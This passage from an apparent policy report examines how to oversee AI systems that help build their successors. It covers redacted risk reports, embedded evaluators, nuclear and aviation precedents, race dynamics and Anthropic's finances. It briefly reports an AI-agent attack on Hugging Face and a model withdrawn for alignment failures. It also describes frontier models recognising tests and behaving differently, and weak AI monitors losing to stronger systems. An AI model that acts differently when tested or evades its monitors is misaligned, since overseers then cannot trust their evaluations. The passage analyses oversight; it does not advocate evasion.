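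Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered this.

Even with full disclosure, a regulator might have ended up with a range of estimates and no clear answer on whether the company had crossed a threshold. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the redacted data. The regulator would still have known which measurements to ask for next. Without judging any model, an agency could also require companies to report basic figures every month, such as how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI. Sarma and colleagues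 note that companies do not systematically report that figure.

### Evaluators inside the building

McCandlish says METR's assessment is separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to host, though he thinks it illustrates their value. METR came to answer a defined set of questions and then left, while an embedded evaluator would stay and could follow decisions as the company made them.

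In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident channel could have read the June alert that led staff to the agents' message board and asked why the test was still running. But asking would have achieved little unless the evaluator could also order a pause or call someone outside the company who could.

How freely an evaluator speaks depends on who controls its access. METR depends on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it needs developers to give it access. Even so, METR wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access again in August. This is decent evidence that needing access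 has not stopped METR from criticizing developers.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR explained that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting beneath the report cited a footnote about the terms of the exercise. According to the reader, companies could leave silently at any time, METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it withheld some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships.

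When companies can quietly withdraw from an assessment before publication, the public record can be distorted even if everything published is accurate. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at three. If two of those three withdraw, readers see one bad result among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%. Evaluators could address this simply by announcing every assessment when it starts. METR also wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

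### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording, under which each company agrees to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
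2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers both training and release, while the June order's pre-release reviews do not cover training. The board committee could also be powerful, because a board can halt a project the same day without going to court. But its members answer to shareholders, who may lose a great deal of money if the project is halted.

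Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The four commitments do not require a company to publish an auditor's findings or give them to the government, and they do not mention AI that does AI research. An auditor could confirm that all of a company's controls work as intended even if none of them limits how far Claude or Astra shapes the next model.

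Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation that the president called "self-policing". The signatories accept in the text, however, that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A developer training one new model every six weeks could train two or three more by then.

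### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants are a close precedent for the embedded evaluator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its own employees at each plant, where they watch operations every day and call in specialists as needed. Its rules give a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The NRC chooses and pays its inspectors, and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. It moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they watch.

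An AI regulator could copy nearly all of this. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund, and the agency would hire the evaluators and assign them to companies, which could not dismiss them. The fee would remove the need for donations or free model credits.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and the legal power to act, but it did not prevent one of the worst near-misses in the US nuclear industry. In 2001 the NRC suspected that nozzles on the reactor were cracking, as they had at similar plants. It considered ordering an inspection by the end of the year, but let the owner run the plant until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had wanted near-absolute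 proof before ordering a shutdown, and had given weight to the cost to the owner.

An AI regulator would feel the same temptation more strongly, because its evidence will usually be weaker than a suspected crack. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

Nuclear regulation also has a way to handle constant small changes. A plant's owner may alter its equipment or procedures without asking the NRC, provided it first evaluates the change against written criteria, such as whether the change would more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis covers. If it would, the owner needs the NRC's approval. The owner keeps a record either way, and inspectors check a sample. US medical regulators do something similar for software that keeps changing after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how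 it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application.

A frontier developer could sort its changes in the same way, sending new graders and training data for approval and making routine repairs itself. The written criteria would be the weak point, because AI researchers have no agreed analysis of how a new grader might affect a model's honesty, whereas nuclear engineers can compare each change with an agreed analysis of how a reactor can fail. A developer could therefore apply the criteria in good faith and still fail to submit a change that needed approval.

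### When the company certifies its own aircraft

Aviation shows the risk of relying on a company's own experts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf, because it could not hire enough specialists to do it all. An FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. MCAS could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

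The FAA had approved a system that then changed. A developer that continuously improves its models creates the same problem every few weeks, and an evaluator who tested the July version may know little about the one in use in September. The remedy is to require developers to report substantial changes to the original assessors in terms they can understand.

Pressure inside the company mattered too. A congressional investigation cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated powers perceived undue pressure. Their salaries and careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were certifying. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

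In December 2018, between the two MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it the following March, three days after the second crash. The agency therefore had the information and the power to act before the second crash.

Airlines became very safe over decades in which regulators delegated most certification work to manufacturers' employees. But aviation regulators could learn from each accident and apply the lesson to every aircraft of that type, and the delegates worked with a mature theory of how aircraft behave. AI auditors would start with neither advantage, which is a reason to give them more independence from the companies they audit than Boeing's delegates had.

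| Assessor | Who chooses them | Who pays | Who controls what happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspector | The NRC | The NRC, mostly from industry fees | The NRC |
| Boeing's delegated employees before the 2020 reform | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | METR publishes its broad conclusions; Anthropic can redact the evidence |
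| External auditor under the accord | The company | The accord does not specify | The company's board committee receives them |

### Can people regulate what they cannot understand?

Money and legislation could overcome all the obstacles described so far. Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute raises a deeper one in two papers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that the governors and the governed have roughly similar minds. A parliament can delegate interest rates to a central bank because its members can follow the bank's reasons, judge its record and take the power back. Rost argues that these checks fail if one side is vastly more capable than the other.

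Rost scores an arrangement on six requirements. Officials must be able to justify its decisions to the people bound by them, and someone must be able to hold it to account. People must be able to correct it or shut it down, and to contest what it does to them. Decisions should be made as close as possible to the people affected, and the arrangement should survive the failure of a part. An imagined superintelligence with limited governing authority fails four of the six for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's scope and building in redundancy. The other two, in justification and contestability, need new political theory in his view.

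His most useful point is that the checks fail together. Courts, auditors and legislators are normally separate safeguards, so one can catch what another misses. But if they all depend on someone being able to evaluate the AI, they all become weaker when nobody can, and adding more committees would provide little protection.

In Rost's imagined case, a superintelligence has authority over people, whereas a regulator of self-improvement would have authority over a company. Officials and Anthropic's researchers have the same kind of mind, and officials can question the researchers, fine the company and send someone to check. The argument applies to the regulator only indirectly, when the company's own staff no longer understand the work they approve.

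The second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), uses the same six requirements to rate six arrangements that already exist or serve as models, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. The ratings run from "strong" to "failing". The paper finds that what keeps overseers from understanding an AI changes as the AI becomes more capable. The sentencing tool COMPAS, which predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers do, is hard to examine because its maker keeps the formula secret. If a court ordered disclosure, anyone with statistical training could assess it. A frontier model may recognise a test and behave differently, so handing over its weights and training logs would not solve the problem. At the highest level of capability, the AI becomes part of the oversight process.

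Rost acknowledges that he made all the ratings alone, using a framework he had invented, and that six cases cannot establish causation. The arrangements for the most capable AI are also the weakest in design, so voluntary commitments may fail because they are voluntary, regardless of how capable the models are. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" for accountability because of its public reviews and its power to recall products, and there is no example of an AI regulator failing with comparable powers.

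He also lists evidence that would count against his theory, including a highly capable system that is opaque because of ordinary commercial secrecy. Anthropic seems to be at least a partial example, because the company redacted much of what the public cannot judge about its research. Disclosure would help. The testing problem is also real, but a regulator can address the secrecy now without waiting for that problem to be solved.

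Regulators can enforce some controls with very little understanding of the AI system. Rost notes that the loss of comparability most harms requirements that depend on people following a system's reasoning, and does less harm to those that let people intervene from outside. An inspector who could not explain how a new model works could still check when its training ended, whether the company used it during the waiting period, and whether its code entered the next training run. Inspectors would need to understand the model once the waiting period ends and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to use.

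### Regulators with AI of their own

The natural reply to Rost is that regulators can use AI too. If AI makes a company's researchers far more productive, it can do the same for inspectors. Inspectors could use AI, as METR already does, to read every change to a company's training code, compare the records with the company's reports and pick out the few cases that a person should examine.

The first difficulty is cost. METR used roughly $400,000 in AI credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident. At that rate, 25 investigations would cost $10 million, as much as Congress allowed CAISI for a year. The price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly, but the volume of records to inspect grows as companies run more agents. A law could require developers to supply the computing power used to inspect them, just as they would pay for inspectors through a fee.

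The regulator would then depend on the companies for the tool as well as the evidence. When METR analyses Anthropic's data with Anthropic's model, the system under investigation helps to investigate itself, which is a mild form of the far end of Rost's scale. There is no sign that Claude has skewed METR's results. But if a future version of Claude had a flaw that made it overlook a certain kind of problem, the inspector's copy would probably overlook it too.

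A regulator could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, or an older one that people have studied for longer. But a rival's model would have access to secrets that Anthropic does not want published, so it would have to run on computers that the rival cannot reach. An older model would be weaker than the systems it inspects, and in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, guards that were much weaker than their opponents usually lost.

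Agencies can still choose tasks that a weaker AI does well. Checking whether a file written by a new model ended up in a training run mostly means matching records, which a modest AI can do reliably if the records are complete. Judging whether a new training recipe will make the next model less honest is far harder, and an inspector using AI would still face most of the uncertainty that the company's own researchers face. Regulators who start with tasks like record matching can enforce a waiting period with ordinary staff and today's tools, provided a law gives them the records and the power to say no.

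## Why do developers keep going when they say the pace is dangerous?

No law yet requires developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one, so each developer sets its own pace. Their leaders often say the industry is moving too fast. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who studies technology businesses at the Wharton School, says the company is asking investors to fund a race to build more autonomous AI while admitting that safety may not keep up.

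Developers usually say they keep going because a company that slowed down alone would lose its competitive position and change little else. Game theory can show when they are right.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to be cautious or to race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for them, counting profit, influence and their share of any disaster.

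| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3 for each | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| **A races** | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for each |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, each chooses whether to race or be cautious. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they were both cautious. Warnings about the danger do not change either developer's choice in this game.

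If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, A does better by being cautious when B is cautious, so joint caution is stable. But joint racing is also stable, because a developer that is cautious alone still gets only 1, compared with 2 if both race. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution gives A an average of 1 + 2p and racing gives 2 + 0.5p, so caution is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Each developer therefore needs good reason to trust the other to be cautious, even though neither would gain by racing against a cautious rival.

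Liability could change the payoffs by making a racing developer pay for the harm it causes, whether or not its rival is racing too. If the expected cost were more than 1, caution would be the better choice either way. But a court can collect only what a company owns, which might be far less than the damage from a catastrophe, and it would collect years later. Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, and thezvi agrees.

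Audits affect payoffs by making a racing developer more likely to be caught. They also affect trust, because a clean audit helps give a developer's rival the two-thirds confidence it needs to be cautious too. Customers could also refuse to buy from a developer that fails an audit, which would hurt the lone racer and send business to the cautious company. If the cautious company's payoff rose from 1 to above 2 while the lone racer's stayed at 2.5, caution would be best whatever the rival did. About 250 customers each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and customers of that size can put conditions in a contract. But they have much more at stake in whether a model leaks their data than in how it helps train its successor.

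### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut safety in a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

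A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means that the leader can safely choose

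s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, and if it falls to 0.3, the leader takes no risk at all.

Adding competitors raises the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Knowledge can also increase the danger. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to about 67%, because a weak team knows it has to cut safety to win.

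The model's percentages can't be used to estimate the real odds, because it assumes a single race with one winner and teams that cannot sign agreements or learn from small accidents. But its assumptions about enmity fit the industry's history well. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not on a path to develop AI safely. A company that thinks its rivals are careless has a sincere reason to want to beat them, and in the model that desire makes it less careful.

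### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November shows most clearly so far how much money is behind these choices. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WGCU puts the total at more than $107 billion, including private placements. At the end of the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, based on shares outstanding.

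On 2 November it had filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised version of its prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) take these figures from it, along with Financial Express:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion, up about 1,200% in a year |
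| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September | $567 million |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | About $132 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases | About $895.4 billion |
| Part of these due within 12 months | About $70 billion |
| Further expected spending without fixed dollar amounts | $150 billion to $175 billion |

Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing power and related buildings and equipment. In a later version of the prospectus, the total was $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

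Anthropic cannot easily get out of most of these deals. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, with a total of $518 billion. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable however much computing Anthropic used. For example, if Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay Google the difference. But it could cancel most of its xAI contracts with 90 days' notice. Nobody has published the equivalent percentage for the $895.4 billion.

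### How fixed costs change the price of a delay

Suppose a developer takes in $20 billion a quarter and spends $18 billion, and delaying its next model cuts revenue by a fifth, to $16 billion. If its costs fall in proportion, to $14.4 billion, it still makes a profit of $1.6 billion. If contracts commit it to paying the full $18 billion, it loses $2 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns of a similar risk in its filing. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its own costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing.

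But if a developer delays training its next model, it could use the chips to serve customers instead. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it has, and between July and September it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this purchase to the quarter's operating loss, although a $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed.

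Running AI models for customers is very profitable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partners' shares. At least two-thirds of its computing spending went to training, research and internal use. A developer without rivals could therefore make more money in the short run by training less.

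Competition makes delay expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters but by only 47% between the second and third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) attributes the slowdown partly to a rough patch in which Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. A chip shortage probably contributed too. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters source cited in *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026). OpenAI was trying to secure their money before Anthropic's flotation. If customers and investors both move to whoever has the newest model, falling a few months behind can cost a developer more than the delayed training run would have.

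Anthropic could easily afford a short delay, but its commitments would make a slowdown lasting years harder to afford. Six weeks of the coming year's payments come to about $8 billion, and the company had $132 billion in cash before the flotation. But Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. At the pace of July to September, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about half just to cover those deals. Anthropic also usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so to slow down in 2028, it would have to decide well before the year starts.

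### Reviewers cost more in time than in salaries

The same pressures apply to the people who check AI's work. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a colleague used to spend 45 minutes reviewing an engineer's daily output, the same care per line would now take nearly 34 hours. Using an AI reviewer instead avoids that delay and saves the colleague's wages for those hours.

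Human review would cost a developer more in delayed releases than in wages. A thousand extra reviewers at $500,000 a year would cost $500 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If the company releases eight models a year, each of which would raise revenue by 10%, and review delays each one by two weeks, each delay would cost about $260 million in lost revenue. That adds up to about $2.1 billion a year, four times the reviewers' pay.

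These numbers are made up, but they suggest that a company could willingly pay for more reviewers and still be under pressure to let them do less. They also suggest that waiting for human review would cost a company less if a rule made every developer wait than if it waited alone, since customers could not leave for a rival that skipped the review.

### Do directors have to put profit first?

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law largely does not require directors to keep racing for shareholders' sake, although people sometimes say it does.

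Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would be following the company's charter. But the duty is hard to enforce against a board that doesn't delay. Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Other people whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue on those grounds.

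OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since October 2025. Its agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California goes further by allowing directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. But in a 2010 case about the website Craigslist, a Delaware court held that directors may not openly give up on making money for shareholders. A board that delayed a model to avoid lawsuits, new regulation or a ruined reputation would meet that standard. Directors can also face lawsuits for neglecting safety. In 2021 the same court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors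 for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot vote for a faster pace. An independent trust elects most of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and Mint reports that four of them can decide an ordinary issue. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that the public will have no voice in running the company and has to trust the founders. thezvi adds that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, whose members look to him more like experts in good governance than in AI safety. This is a weakness if the founders want to go too fast, but it also means that almost nobody can stop them from slowing down.

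Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' options, of which Anthropic has 1.77 billion outstanding. The first, mild test of investors' reaction came on 30 November, when Amodei announced a six-week delay to the company's next model. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times. They had fallen below $83 the week before, so other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious problem.

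### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the game above, this is the sensible policy for a developer that doubts its rivals will be cautious, but it also gives those rivals less reason to expect caution from Anthropic.

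OpenAI paused more than other developers, usually after something had gone wrong. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. Brockman, the company's president, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that it also temporarily stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*.

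OpenAI stayed in the market after the withdrawal by offering a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same price as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was rolling out that week. By late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon to very positive early reactions. Google's steady releases show that a developer that pauses has to expect continued releases from a rival that sees no reason to stop. They do not prove that Google was less careful, since its models may not have had the same faults.

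OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which nobody ever stops. But a company has ordinary commercial reasons to hold back a product that ignores its instructions, so the pauses are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down for a danger that had not yet appeared.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. thezvi had read the October prospectus as ruling out any slowdown by Anthropic alone, beyond hosting evaluators, but Anthropic announced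 this delay five weeks later.

The company was still competing, however. It released Claude Fable 5.2 the week before the flotation, according to thezvi's *AI #194*. A company that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning.

#### Six weeks out of three months

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and both moved at the same speed, a six-week delay would use up about half of the lead, and a second one would use up the rest. If the lead were only one month, a single delay would put Anthropic two weeks behind.

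On these assumptions, Anthropic could delay and stay in the lead, which is also when its revised policy would allow a pause. The decision is good evidence that it will give up part of a lead for safety, but not that it would accept falling behind. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader likewise becomes more careful the further ahead it is. The real test would come in January if Anthropic were still unhappy with its safeguards and a rival had caught up.

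If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a six-week delay now postpones as much progress as a three-month delay would have at the old pace. A lead of a given number of weeks is also worth more, so faster progress increases both developers' need for delays and how far each delay sets them back.

### Altman and Brockman ask for common rules

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and say these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing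 each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future.

Their account of the September pause is the clearest statement by a developer of the problem in the game. They write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, a developer cannot tell whether the probability that its rivals will be cautious is above two-thirds or close to zero.

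Common standards could supply the knowledge, but only if somebody checks that companies follow them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They also give governments no particular role. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more open to one in September, when he wrote that companies' own safety frameworks might have to become widely mandated standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

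OpenAI has begun by publishing its perplexity scores over time, which it describes as commercially sensitive. This is a real concession, but the scores may be the wrong kind of information to share. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that teams can take more risk when they know more about capabilities, for instance because a laggard learns how far behind it is. Information about caution, such as whether a rival has really stopped a training run, would build trust, but perplexity scores don't provide it. If developers had already agreed on a limit, the scores would be more useful because they could help show who had crossed it.

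### A race to the top?

Amodei has long argued that competition can also promote safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

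In the game, this raises the cautious developer's payoff. The mechanism is believable because a few hundred researchers are valuable enough for companies to compete over them. It also worked recently, when Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators and OpenAI soon made the same promise.

Amodei says a leading company has more influence over others, but he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this tradeoff is a bad one because Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, pushes its rivals to race there too, and the "top" it sets is still far too low. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is weaker.

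thezvi also doubts that the evaluators are getting the access they were promised. Companies turned out to have intellectual property to protect, so what they provide falls short of what an employee would see. The journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic points to a similar gap. Amodei expects the public sharing of detailed risk analyses to improve oversight, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that the race itself limits how much a leading company can share.

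Competition for recruits and customers probably does most to encourage practices that are visible and fairly cheap. Hosting an evaluator costs little compared with a training run, and a company can advertise it. A long delay costs far more and benefits rivals that don't match it. If another developer responded to Anthropic's six-week delay with a similar one, that would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's theory than stories about recruitment. Amodei himself does not seem to expect the example to be enough. He supports legislation and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

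### Lobbying for and against limits

A law could change the incentives for every developer at once, so companies and their investors have good reason to spend money to influence legislation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

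These sums are large for politics but small for the AI business. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $125 million in about 16 hours and $20 million in less than three. Either side could multiply its spending with little effect on its finances.

The main dispute is over preemption, where a federal law stops states from making their own rules. In 2025, supporters tried to block state regulation without replacing it with a federal safety law. Companies reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules, but preemption without a federal standard would remove the only legal limits in the United States and leave developers to restrain one another. Amodei opposes broad preemption, and thezvi would accept it for subjects such as deepfakes and content labelling, but not for frontier safety.

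Brockman's donations do not necessarily contradict his essay, since someone can oppose state laws and still want common standards across the industry. But they make it important to know whether he would support a binding federal law in place of the state ones, which he doesn't say in the essay. Support for regulation doesn't prove a company's good faith either, because the company can gain from a weak law that reassures the public and changes little. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, calls the system that the big AI companies have proposed "tantamount to self-regulation".

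Voters and officials can judge a company by what it asks for. A developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that binds both itself and its rivals, with outside verification and penalties large enough to deter violations. By that standard, Amodei's five principles are a more convincing request than the voluntary limits in OpenAI's essay, although he has not yet specified some of the most important numbers.

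### Would they stop if everyone else did?

The race explains why a company might keep going against its own better judgement, but the company might not stop even if the race ended. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they cannot.

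thezvi wants him to answer a question that the writer Scott Alexander has posed, which is whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. thezvi suspects that Amodei would still say no. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it could not build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

Developers' reasons for continuing affect which remedies could work. The game assumed that both developers value joint caution at 3 and joint racing at 2. Suppose one of them values joint caution at only 1.5 because it thinks caution delays cures and prevents few disasters. That developer would race against a cautious rival even with the payoff for racing alone cut to 2.5. Trust and common standards would not change its mind, so a regulator would have to impose a penalty of more than 1 for racing or be able to stop the work directly.

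## Can governments check that other countries keep to a limit?

A national limit binds developers in only one country. If American companies had to wait 60 days before a new model could work on its successor, Chinese companies could carry on as before, and the case for repealing the rule would get stronger every month. Governments would then be in much the same position as competing companies, except that no legislature can impose a rule on all of them.

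How long one country could keep to a limit alone depends on its lead and on how much the limit slows it down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the US stopped completely, it would lose that lead in seven months, or in around six according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). But a waiting period that lengthened each model generation from 90 days to 120 would only slow American developers to three-quarters of their old speed. They would lose about three months of lead a year and stay ahead for 28 months. One country could therefore keep a mild limit alone for some time, but would soon need others to join a strict one.

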